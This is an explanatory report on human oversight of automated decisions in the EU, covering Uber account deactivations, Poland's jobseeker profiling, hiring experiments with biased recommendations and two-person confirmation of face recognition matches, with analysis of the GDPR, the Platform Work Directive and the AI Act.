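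The AI Act also requires competent overseers with authority, but it gives them no comparable protection against dismissal. The protection matters because reinstating a driver who turns out to be a cheat is a visible mistake, whereas hardly anyone notices when a reviewer wrongly confirms a removal.

These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to let companies, in some cases, make decisions by software alone even if a person could have made them. If that change were adopted, these rules would still require platforms to have a human suspend an account.

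Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which draws on a count by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of its requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employee status. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. The Commission can take late states to the CJEU, which can fine them.

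Drivers gain little until their state writes the directive into national law, because a directive generally does not bind private companies before then. The Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters and where the drivers won their case, is not among the four.

### One deactivation under both sets of rules

Suppose a driver in Milan collects 20 cancellation fees on a Friday night because a concert has ended and passengers keep switching cars. The platform's software flags this as fraud.

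Under the GDPR, a driver's rights depend on how much a person is involved in closing the account. If the software closes it by itself, the platform needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, and on request it must explain the rule and have a person look at the case. If a reviewer approves the closure without calling the driver, the driver may have to persuade a court that the review was symbolic. If the reviewer investigates properly and still makes a mistake, these rights do not apply, but the driver still has the right to see the personal data that the platform holds.

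The Directive gives the driver the same rights in all these situations, because those rights cover decisions that an automated system takes or supports. The platform must therefore explain a decision even if a person signs it. The table shows what the driver would learn at each stage, assuming that Italy's law follows the wording of the Directive. The duties in the last column apply only if the software is a high-risk AI system, and they begin in December 2027.

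| Stage | GDPR, if the decision is solely automated | Platform Work Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | That the platform makes such decisions, and the logic behind them | Which automated systems the platform uses, and the grounds for suspending or closing accounts | That the driver is subject to the system |
| At the decision | No automatic right to individual reasons | Written reasons, no later than the day the decision takes effect | No individual reasons |
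| After the decision, on request | The procedure and principles applied to the driver's data, and a review by a person | An explanation from a contact person, and a review with a reasoned reply within two weeks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

In Milan, the driver would read that the account was closed over cancellation fees and could reply with the time and place of the concert. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. But the platform may take two weeks to reply, and a driver who earns €150 a day would lose €1,500 over those ten working days.

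Written reasons also help people who would not think to ask. In an AP survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they have a right to human intervention when a computer makes a decision about them.

The Directive does not specify how much the person who takes the decision must do. Even a reviewer who confirms every signal within seconds is human, so courts will probably have to ask, as the Amsterdam court did, about the reviewer's expertise, contact with the driver and evidence of real consideration.

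### Telling workers about the system

The notice that Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to give workers and their representatives comes before any driver is under suspicion. This notice could cover fraud detection, because Annex III includes AI systems meant to monitor workers or make decisions about ending their contracts.

Article 26(7) requires an employer to announce the system, but not to get consent or explain how the system works or who reviews its output. The Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before they introduce such systems or change them substantially. Under either law, representatives can use the notice to ask early on who will check the fraud signals. Because they hear from many drivers, they can also judge whether a wrongful removal was a rare mistake, which a single driver cannot do.

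Many drivers may fall outside Article 26(7) because it binds only "deployers who are employers", according to the text published by the European Commission. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined in January 2026 to treat all Uber drivers as employees. A self-employed driver would have to rely on the general notice in Article 26(11). The Platform Work Directive may bring more drivers under Article 26(7) because it presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform must then prove otherwise.

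The Act may not cover simple software, because according to one of its recitals, the definition of an AI system excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Uber's cancellation-fee rule, which counts fees and trips, could well be such a program. A driver flagged by a simple counting rule would then have to rely on the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive, which apply to automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI.

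## Jobseekers sorted by a score in Poland

Poland's job offices left better evidence of how often staff disagreed with software than the Amsterdam judges had in the Uber case. Between 2014 and 2019, software scored people who registered as unemployed and placed them in one of three groups, which determined the help they could get. A clerk could change the group but rarely did.

### The questionnaire and the three profiles

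Before the reform, job office staff chose help for each person individually, and practice varied from place to place. In 2014 parliament divided the available help into three "profiles of assistance". A jobseeker could then receive only help from their own profile.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (2018) describes the procedure in its judgment on the scheme. Every job office used the same software, which included a 24-question questionnaire. The software filled in eight answers from the person's registration data, such as age, gender and time out of work. A clerk asked the other questions in an interview and matched what the person said to a fixed list of answers. If someone gave several reasons for registering and the system accepted only one, the clerk had to choose.

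The software then turned the answers into points from 0 to 8. Some points measured the person's distance from the labour market and others their readiness to work. Low education, long unemployment, not looking for work independently and registering to claim social assistance scored highest. A high total meant poor job prospects.

| Profile | Whom the score placed there | Share of jobseekers | Help available |
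|---|---|---|---|
| I | People with the best prospects | 2–5% | Job placement, with training, grants or vouchers only in justified cases |
| II | People with middling prospects | About two thirds | Most services, including training, counselling and subsidies |
| III | People with the worst prospects, or with apparently no interest in a job | About 30% | Special programmes, group counselling and supported employment, but no regular training |

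The shares come from *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. Niklas adds that, in practice, job offices had little to offer people in profile III, so the people furthest from a job often got the least help.

The score was a doubtful measure of jobseekers' needs. An internal ministry report set targets of 20% of jobseekers in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and the developers tuned the formula on pilot data to come close to them. They did not test whether the groups matched people's needs or their chances of finding work. Mazur and co-authors conclude that the gaps between the law and the algorithm point to political decisions that go far beyond adapting a legal text.

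Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights foundation, objected that sorting people by disability or place of residence led to discrimination. According to AlgorithmWatch, the state audit office found that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III.

### How often clerks changed the profile

According to a government memorandum to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the clerk who conducted the interview made the final decision. But clerks overrode the computer in just under 1% of cases, according to early statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch, and later research put the share of corrected profiles below 4%.

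Niklas gives two reasons. Staff mostly lacked the time to consider each case in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The procedure added to both problems, because clerks had to enter a detailed justification in the file only when they disagreed with the computer. The software also did not show how it applied its formula, so a clerk who found a profile odd could not easily tell which answer had decided the result.

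Research on over-reliance has mostly looked at the limits of human judgment. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) finds that policy, organisation, professional role and technology also shaped how Polish caseworkers oversaw the algorithm. If that is right, training staff to be aware of automation bias would have helped only a little, because it would not have given them more time or protected them from a supervisor's criticism.

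The averages don't show how widely offices differed in their use of overrides. The Tribunal noted that nobody had complete and current data on overrides, but it cited figures that Panoptykon had collected from 35 offices in 2015. Clerks in some offices changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while clerks in others almost never did, or did so only when the jobseeker asked in writing. Even offices with similar numbers of jobseekers differed considerably.

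Override counts also miss some of the influence clerks had on the profiles. Clerks entered 16 of the 24 answers, and some used this to steer the software towards the profile they wanted. The records would show such a case as the clerk accepting the software's result.

### What an override rate can show

In the symbols of the error formula (error share *e*, catch rate *d*, wrongful-override rate *w*), an office's override rate is:

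override rate = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*w*

An office usually knows only what share of profiles its clerks change. In an office where clerks change 60 of 10,000 profiles, that share is 0.6%. If 15% of the profiles are wrong and every change is right, the clerks have corrected 60 of 1,500 errors, a catch rate of 4%. The other 1,440 people keep the wrong profile.

The 15% is an assumption. With a different error share, the same override rate describes a very different group of clerks:

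| Error share of the score | Wrong profiles among 10,000 | Highest possible catch rate if clerks change 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 60 | 100% |
| 2% | 200 | 30% |
| 5% | 500 | 12% |
| 15% | 1,500 | 4% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2% |

The last column gives a maximum, because it assumes clerks never overturn a correct profile. If half of the 60 changes were mistakes, the catch rate at a 15% error share would fall to 2%, and the office would end up with 1,500 wrong profiles, as many as without any review.

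A rate of 0.6% therefore cannot show by itself that clerks were careless. If the score was right 99.4% of the time, they may have caught every error. But the rate does limit how many errors they can have corrected, to at most 60 in every 10,000 profiles. If 15% of profiles were wrong, clerks could have caught at most 27% of the errors even at a rate of 4%, the upper figure for Poland.

In a ministry survey of all job offices, almost 45% of respondents said that profiling did not help to direct assistance better, while almost 35% found it useful. The survey recorded opinions rather than errors, but it gives reason to doubt that the score was wrong in fewer than one case in a hundred.

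The differences between offices are more informative. All offices used the same questionnaire and formula, so the error share should be similar wherever the jobseekers are similar. If one office changes 5% of profiles and a comparable one changes 0.1%, either the first is overturning correct profiles or the second is letting errors through. A ministry could detect this problem from its own records without knowing the true error share.

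To measure the catch rate, an office has to know which profiles were wrong. It could draw 1,000 files at random and ask experienced advisers to assess each person without seeing the score. If the advisers rejected the software's profile in 150 cases, and clerks had already changed 6 of those, the catch rate would be 4%. People could dispute the result, because advisers disagree about what a person needs. Waiting to see who finds work would not settle which profiles were wrong either, because the profile determined the help each person received.

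### The ruling and the end of the scheme

Poland's human rights commissioner complained to the Constitutional Tribunal that jobseekers had no adequate way to appeal against their profile, and that a minister had decided which personal data the offices would use. The Tribunal ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018. *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the official English version of the ruling, records the Tribunal's finding that the constitution did not require a separate appeal. The scheme ended instead because the Tribunal struck down the clause that left the method of profiling to the minister, though it delayed the effect by twelve months.

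The minister had argued that an appeal body would have to judge a conversation that nobody had recorded, and would in effect have to do the profiling again. That argument supports keeping records more than it supports refusing appeals, because a second person could have checked the clerks' selected answers if the clerks had also written down what people said. Jobseekers could request a new profile at any time, but the request went to the same office.

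Parliament could have tried to save the scheme by writing the list of data into the statute, but the government abandoned it. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes this mainly to the ruling and to an evaluation in the job offices. The clause lapsed in June 2019, and profiling ended that year. No court had decided whether the clerks' review was real.

### Dutch fraud flags and Austrian job prospects

A Polish clerk had at least spoken to the person, while reviewers in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal started from an unexplained risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities used a model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being inaccurate. When the model flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case manually but received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's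 *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

An official who sees only the score has little basis for disagreeing with it. They have to search the whole file, and may take any small irregularity as confirmation.

The model also changed as it learned from experience. Amnesty International describes a loop in which the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, with no meaningful human oversight to stop it. An override rate would have been an even poorer guide here than in Poland. Officials examined only the flagged files, so the share of flags they dismissed could have revealed false alarms but not inaccurate applications that the model missed.

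In Austria, the dispute was about whether advisers made the decisions themselves. The public employment service, AMS, had developed a model that estimated jobseekers' prospects in the labour market. The data protection authority ruled against it in August 2020. According to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), one of the authority's concerns was that advisers might in individual cases rely on the profiling alone. The AMS pointed to its guidelines and instructions meant to stop advisers from adopting the result without question.

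The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment and ordered a fresh review. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. According to Eurofound, it held that the model did not breach the GDPR and that advisers kept full authority to decide. The authority's 2020 decision is therefore void.

The AMS's court victory has no practical effect. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the project is over and that the AMS had to delete all the data connected with the model after the 2020 decision. Guidelines can establish that advisers are allowed to depart from a score, but the Polish figures show why this doesn't determine how often they will. Nobody can now make the same comparison in Austria because the data has been deleted.

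### What the AI Act would ask of a job office

The Polish software might have fallen outside the AI Act because people wrote its scoring rules. A government that revived profiling today could well train a model on past cases, and that model would be an AI system. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services. This probably includes a model that decides who may apply for training, although a ministry could dispute that training is essential.

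A ministry that commissioned such a model would be the provider, and the local job offices in almost 350 towns and cities would be the deployers. The offices would have to tell jobseekers that the model is being used and give their clerks the support that Article 26 requires. A clerk who has no time to consider a case and has reason to fear the supervisor lacks that support, and arguably the required authority too.

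Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty falls mainly on public bodies and private companies that provide public services, but it also covers deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The table lists the required contents of the assessment, filled in with the facts of the Polish scheme.

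| What the assessment must describe | What a Polish job office could have written |
|---|---|
| The process in which the office uses the system | The interview after registration and the choice of help |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Once for each person who registers, and again on request |
| The groups of people it is likely to affect | The registered unemployed, about 1.07 million nationwide in late 2017 |
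| The specific risks of harm to them | Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents lose access to regular training more often |
| How the office implements human oversight, following the provider's instructions | A clerk conducts the interview and can change the profile with written reasons |
| What it will do if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | The same office sets a new profile on request |

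The entry on human oversight would have been accurate without showing that clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Article 27 requires a description of the oversight measures but no estimate of how well they work. An office that wanted to know how well they work would add how many minutes a clerk has per case, how it will estimate the share of wrong profiles, and what override rate would lead it to investigate. It would also state whether clerks must justify agreeing with the computer as well as disagreeing.

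The row on risks could be the more useful one. An office that expects single mothers to be placed in profile III too often could have a second adviser review those cases before the profile takes effect. That would focus review on the cases where a mistake would harm the jobseeker most.

Deployers must update the assessment when the facts change and send the results to the market surveillance authority, but they don't need its approval. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the findings. In Poland, the ministry kept the questionnaire and scoring rules secret because it feared that jobseekers would learn the right answers. Panoptykon had to go to court to obtain the questionnaire and rules.

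In similar cases, Article 27 also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment or on one carried out by the provider. The job offices could therefore all adopt a single assessment from the ministry. This would be sensible for the section on groups at risk, since the formula is the same everywhere. It would work badly for the section on oversight, because clerks in some Polish offices changed profiles on their own initiative, while those in others waited for a written request.

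## Recruiters who follow a biased recommendation

Poland's records show how rarely clerks changed a profile, but not what they would have decided without the software. Experiments can test this by giving people the same task with and without a recommendation, and two research teams have done so for hiring.

### Shortlists that copied the software

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. The participants came from an online research panel and were not professional recruiters. For each vacancy, they had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview.

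Two of the candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Their names and memberships of student and cultural associations signalled which group they belonged to. The researchers used pretests to choose four work histories of nearly equal quality. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the team discarded every trial in which a participant picked that person. It also removed some trials because of a programming error, which left 1,526.

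Each participant screened one vacancy without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The team based the moderate bias on how strongly three real language models preferred White candidates, and also reversed that preference. With complete bias, the software recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants learned the purpose of the study only at the end.

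Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they picked two White candidates.

| Recommendation | High-status jobs: software favoured White candidates | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: software favoured White candidates | Low-status jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
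| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Complete bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Complete bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When the software's bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. They differed significantly only when the bias was complete, and participants still mostly followed the software. At 90%, White candidates would get an interview about 95% of the time and the other candidates about 55%.

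The four candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the software's recommendation as a tie-breaker without making an identifiable mistake. The experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate. But recruiters face many near-ties, and small biases in the same direction add up across them.

Doubting the software only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when a complete bias matched common stereotypes, such as by favouring White candidates for high-status jobs. When the bias went against those stereotypes, their choices changed by 49%. People may fail to resist a bias they don't expect because they don't notice it.

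Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it after. The test, common in workplace bias training, is a sorting task that measures how quickly someone links a group with an idea such as high status. Those who took it first chose candidates who defied the stereotype up to 13% more often. This is weak evidence that the order mattered, because none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant, and a person's score on the test did not predict their choices.

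### Professionals who often ignored the software

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment and paid them according to how well they chose (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were also real people, 528 members of the public who added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to pay back. The team trained models to predict both results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left out both.

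Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 saw recommendations from a generic one. The researchers told the last two groups which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals chose the applicant the software most strongly recommended only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one and rated the two as equally fair despite the explanation, so the warning had little effect.

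Bankers would have earned more by following the software. The applicants they chose repaid 107 to 110 points on a loan of 100, whereas the recommended applicants would have repaid 115 with the fair model and 120 with the generic one. The generic model discriminated but predicted better, so it was the more profitable of the two in this experiment. That advantage may be overstated, because the team trained the models on the same 528 people from whom the professionals chose.

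The recommendations changed who got chosen even though reviewers departed from the software in 45% of cases, a rate that would make them look like the opposite of Poland's clerks in an organisation's logs. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, and this preference disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model, they chose Italian applicants less often. The researchers' two accounts differ on how the generic model affected women. The report's detailed results describe a bias against men that shrank, while the peer-reviewed *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) describes a bias against men that turned into discrimination against women. The reversal was clearest among male professionals.

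The two experiments give very different figures for how often people follow AI, so neither can safely be assumed to apply to a particular company. The American participants had little time and nothing at stake in choosing well, while the Europeans had a financial incentive and a table of each applicant's characteristics. In both experiments, a biased recommendation shifted the results in the direction of its bias.

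### Personal preferences and company norms

Before seeing any applicants, the European professionals stated which characteristics they preferred. The more strongly they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose applicants from that group. This link was about equally strong with the fair model, the generic model and no AI. German professionals still disfavoured Italian applicants even with a fair model, so their overrides brought back a bias that the developers had removed.

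The result is also evidence against the worry that fair software could make discrimination worse. In theory, a biased recruiter who relies on software to judge ability precisely can apply the bias more consistently, because fewer applicants from the disfavoured group get through by luck. If this had happened, personal preferences would have mattered more with AI than without it.

The researchers interviewed 13 participants to learn about company norms. The interviewees saw themselves as representatives of their employer, put its interests above their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge its guidelines. This evidence is weaker than that on personal preferences because it rests on what a few volunteers said, but it is consistent with the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and said they never found out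 whether a decision had been right.

Recruiters believed that they judged "soft" qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview, better than software could. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with real recruitment, casts doubt on this. The results suggest that AI identified soft skills and potential that people overlooked, and that several cognitive biases affected the recruiters' assessments.

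### A job portal where human review helped

A field study from Denmark is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Since 2023, the portal's recruiters have seen a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. They can use the list or skip it.

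Recruiters who searched by themselves produced lists that were fairer to women and men than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's candidates first and then searched for more.

Two features of the portal may explain the difference from the experiments. It hides names, photos and gender, so recruiters cannot easily act on a preference for men or women. Recruiters can also add people the software left out, whereas participants in the experiments could only choose among the applicants they were shown.

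Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, partly based on how difficult the job seemed, so the study was not a randomised trial and some of the gap could reflect the kind of job. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired.

### Why a recruiter cannot see the bias in one file

Suppose that 200 people apply to a company, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and the groups are equally qualified. Software recommends 80 of them for interview:

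| How strong the application is | Group A: recommended | Group B: recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly suitable | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Borderline | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Clearly unsuitable | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

A recruiter who checks all 200 files will find no obvious mistake, because the software recommended every clearly suitable applicant and no clearly unsuitable one. For a borderline applicant either answer is defensible, so the recruiter has no reason to overturn the software's recommendation. The error share in the formula is therefore zero. Yet group A's chance of an interview is 50% and group B's is 30%. If the software had treated the groups alike, it would have recommended 40 from each.

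The gap is hard to notice even for a recruiter who is looking for it. If ten recruiters share the work, each handles 20 files. A typical recruiter sees ten applicants from each group, with five recommended from group A and three from group B. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about two times in three. Across all 200 files, a gap of 50 to 30 or more would arise by chance only about once in 170 times.

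### What a check on the totals would add

The company could add a human review checkpoint for the batch, where a named person compares the groups' selection rates in both the software's recommendations and the recruiters' final choices before any invitations go out. A gap in the recommendations points to the software, but if the gap appears only in the final choices, it points to the recruiters, as it would have with the German professionals who used a fair model.

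That person needs the authority to hold the invitations. In the example, they could send the 80 borderline files to recruiters who have not seen the recommendations, and leave the other 120 alone. They could also suspend the tool, like the second overseer in the hiring example from *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

How to group the figures matters as much as whether to collect them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions, all screened with software from one vendor, Pymetrics, that scores applicants on online games. In 10.62% of the positions, the software's recommendations had an adverse impact on Black applicants under a US rule of thumb, which says a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the most-selected group's. In the table above, group B's rate is three fifths of group A's.

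Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Pymetrics had found no disparity of that size when it pooled all applicants. Pooling can hide bias because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If the invented company's software recommended 30 from group A and 50 from group B for a second vacancy, the pooled total would be 80 of 200 for each group, despite a large gap in each vacancy.

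Pymetrics stores an applicant's scores and reuses them for up to 330 days, so if someone applies to two of its clients in that time, both use the same scores. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Each employer sees only its own rejections, so only the vendor or an authority could find this pattern. Recruiters reviewed only the applicants the software recommended, so they could not reverse its rejections.

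A check on totals requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. At Jobindex, about 41% of the CVs came with a self-reported gender, the portal inferred it for another 36%, and it was unknown for the rest. Ethnic origin is even harder to check, because the GDPR restricts the use of such data. In the example, about ten borderline applicants from group B missed an interview because of their group, but the check can't identify which of the 30 rejected applicants they were, so only a fresh review of all 30 would give them another chance.

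When a vacancy has few applicants, a gap between groups may be pure chance. An employer could combine results for the same type of job over several months, but would then find any bias later.

The AI Act does not explicitly require deployers to make this comparison. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training data for bias before they sell a system. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend also testing the decisions made after a person intervenes and reviewing the overrides for bias.

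### Why a human reviewer does not change the tool's legal class

These results support the European Commission's position, in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, that a human reviewer does not take a recruitment tool out of the high-risk class. If people largely adopt a tool's recommendation, the tool influences who gets the job even though a person makes the final decision. The law firm DLA Piper draws this conclusion for employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), writing that tools that materially influence employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final one.

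Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for recruitment or selection, in particular to target job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. The only exemption, in Article 6(3), is for low-risk systems that do a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment, improve finished work, or detect patterns in earlier human decisions or departures from them. Systems that detect such patterns or departures qualify only if they do not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A system that fits none of these descriptions remains high-risk even if a recruiter is involved.

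An AI system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. In EU law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Most AI in recruitment and performance management does this, so McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that a substantial share of HR tools cannot use the exemption.

Software that ranks CVs by predicted suitability is high-risk because it evaluates and profiles candidates, even if a recruiter reads every CV, ignores the ranking half of the time and makes every decision personally. A scheduling tool that finds a free hour in two calendars, after a recruiter has chosen whom to interview, does not evaluate anyone. It may fall outside Annex III entirely, and even if it falls within it, the tool performs a narrow procedural task.

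The scheduling tool would lose that status if its provider added a feature that gave the earliest slots to the most promising candidates, because the tool would then have to predict who they are. Software for checking totals could lose it too. A program that compares groups' selection rates after the recruiters have decided might count as detecting patterns in earlier decisions, but one that scores each recruiter's performance would profile the recruiters.

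The Commission took comments on its draft guidelines until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and had not adopted a final version by 20 November. The details of how it interprets human involvement could therefore change. The guidelines could not remove the rule that profiling always makes an Annex III system high-risk, because that rule is in Article 6(3) itself.

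## Face matches that two people must confirm

The AI Act requires two people to confirm some face matches, but the police, whose mistakes can put someone in jail, may be exempt. Researchers can measure how often people confirm a wrong match, because two photos either show the same person or they don't. Other decisions can be harder to check, since a recruiter choosing between two equally good applicants may have no right answer.

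### How a search produces look-alikes

Face recognition software turns a photo into a set of numbers, called a template, and calculates how similar two templates are. Verification is a single comparison, as when an airport gate compares a traveller with their passport photo. Identification means comparing a photo of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with every photo in a database. The software then typically shows the operator a candidate list of the most similar photos, ranked by score.

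A search can return a list of candidates even when the person isn't in the database, and every candidate is then a stranger who looks like them. Operators can set a minimum score, but in a large database some strangers will pass even a strict one. Suppose one in a million pairs of strangers scores above the minimum. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) reports that police hold about 5.5 million face photos in Germany and 30 million in Hungary. If each photo showed a different person, a search would return five or six wrong people on average in Germany and 30 in Hungary. They would also be hard to rule out by eye, because the software picked them for their resemblance.

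By 2021, police in 16 member states were already using facial recognition to search recorded images, according to a count that Tracol cites. The AI Act calls this "post-remote" identification because the comparison happens after a significant delay. Live systems scan people as they pass a camera.

### The two-person rule and its exemption

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, both live and after the event. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover gates that only check whether people are who they claim to be.

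The accompanying recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, makes the rule easier to meet. The two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the operator who ran the search. It can be enough for the system's logs to record both checks automatically. Neither the rule nor the recital defines "separately", so two officers might comply by looking at the same screen in turn, even if the second can see the first one's approval. The rule also doesn't require them to look at anything beyond the photos.

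The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Without such a law, police must follow the rule from 2 December 2027. The general oversight duties in Article 14(1) to (4) apply either way.

Article 26(10) sets further limits on police searches of recorded images:

- To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, police need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours.
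- They may not search without a link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of an offence or a specific missing person.
- They may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.
- They must record each search in the police file and report on their use of the system every year.

Police do not need the authorisation to first identify a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This would cover identifying an unknown thief from a shop's camera, for example, so many ordinary searches will probably need no authorisation. *The AI Act isn’t enough*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, criticises the looser rules for recorded footage because police could still use such footage to identify people at a protest.

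The ban on decisions based "solely" on the output raises the same problem as the GDPR's wording, because it is unclear how much a human must contribute. If courts follow the SCHUFA reasoning, a decision would still be based solely on the output when an officer merely agrees with the software. Under a narrower reading of the word, one glance at the two photos might be enough to satisfy the rule.

### How often people confirm the wrong face

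The classic test of candidate lists is *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), which used photos from real applications to Australia's passport office. For each photo, software found the eight most similar faces among more than a million. Half of the lists included an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that they weren't there.

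Untrained participants and passport officers who used the software in their daily work were both right 48% of the time, compared with 69% for seven specialist examiners. Officers with more years in the job did no better than those with fewer, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. A passport office would therefore learn more about its reviewers' accuracy by testing them than by counting their years of service.

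An earlier verdict on a match also influences reviewers. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 volunteers pairs of similar faces, some labelled with an earlier verdict. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly judged 19% of unlabelled pairs to be the same person, compared with 25% of pairs labelled "same" and 17% of pairs labelled "different".

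The label changed how much similarity the volunteers needed before calling two faces a match, but it didn't make them worse at telling faces apart. A person's verdict influenced them as much as a computer's, even though more of them distrusted other people's judgment than the computer's. That influence matters for any rule that relies on a second reviewer.

More recent work shows that people sometimes give up correct answers when a system disagrees with them. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to judge pairs of faces and then showed them the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, but they would have done better by always accepting the system's answer. On the pairs the system got wrong, they abandoned a correct answer in 138 of 774 cases.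 Participants who had only guessed switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had felt certain.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on current software. The study showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of strangers that four commercial algorithms would wrongly match, with no label and no time limit. Reviewers wrongly confirmed 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest of three security settings and 21% at the strictest. A strict setting lets fewer false matches through, but the ones that remain look more alike.

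The choice of software also affected how many false matches the reviewers accepted. At the strictest setting, they accepted nearly twice as many from some algorithms as from others, although the algorithms were about equally accurate by themselves. A police force that compares products only on software accuracy would miss this difference.

Reviewers recognised only 67% of the true matches, with "not sure" counting as a rejection. At the strictest setting, they therefore caught 79% of the wrong matches but also rejected 33% of the true ones. At those rates, review lowers the total number of errors only if more than about 29% of the matches are wrong. At a passport gate, where nearly every match is right, an untrained person who rechecked all of them would cause more errors than they fixed. The same reviewer would help a great deal with a search that returns five wrong people and at most one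 right one, because the share of wrong matches is well above 29%.

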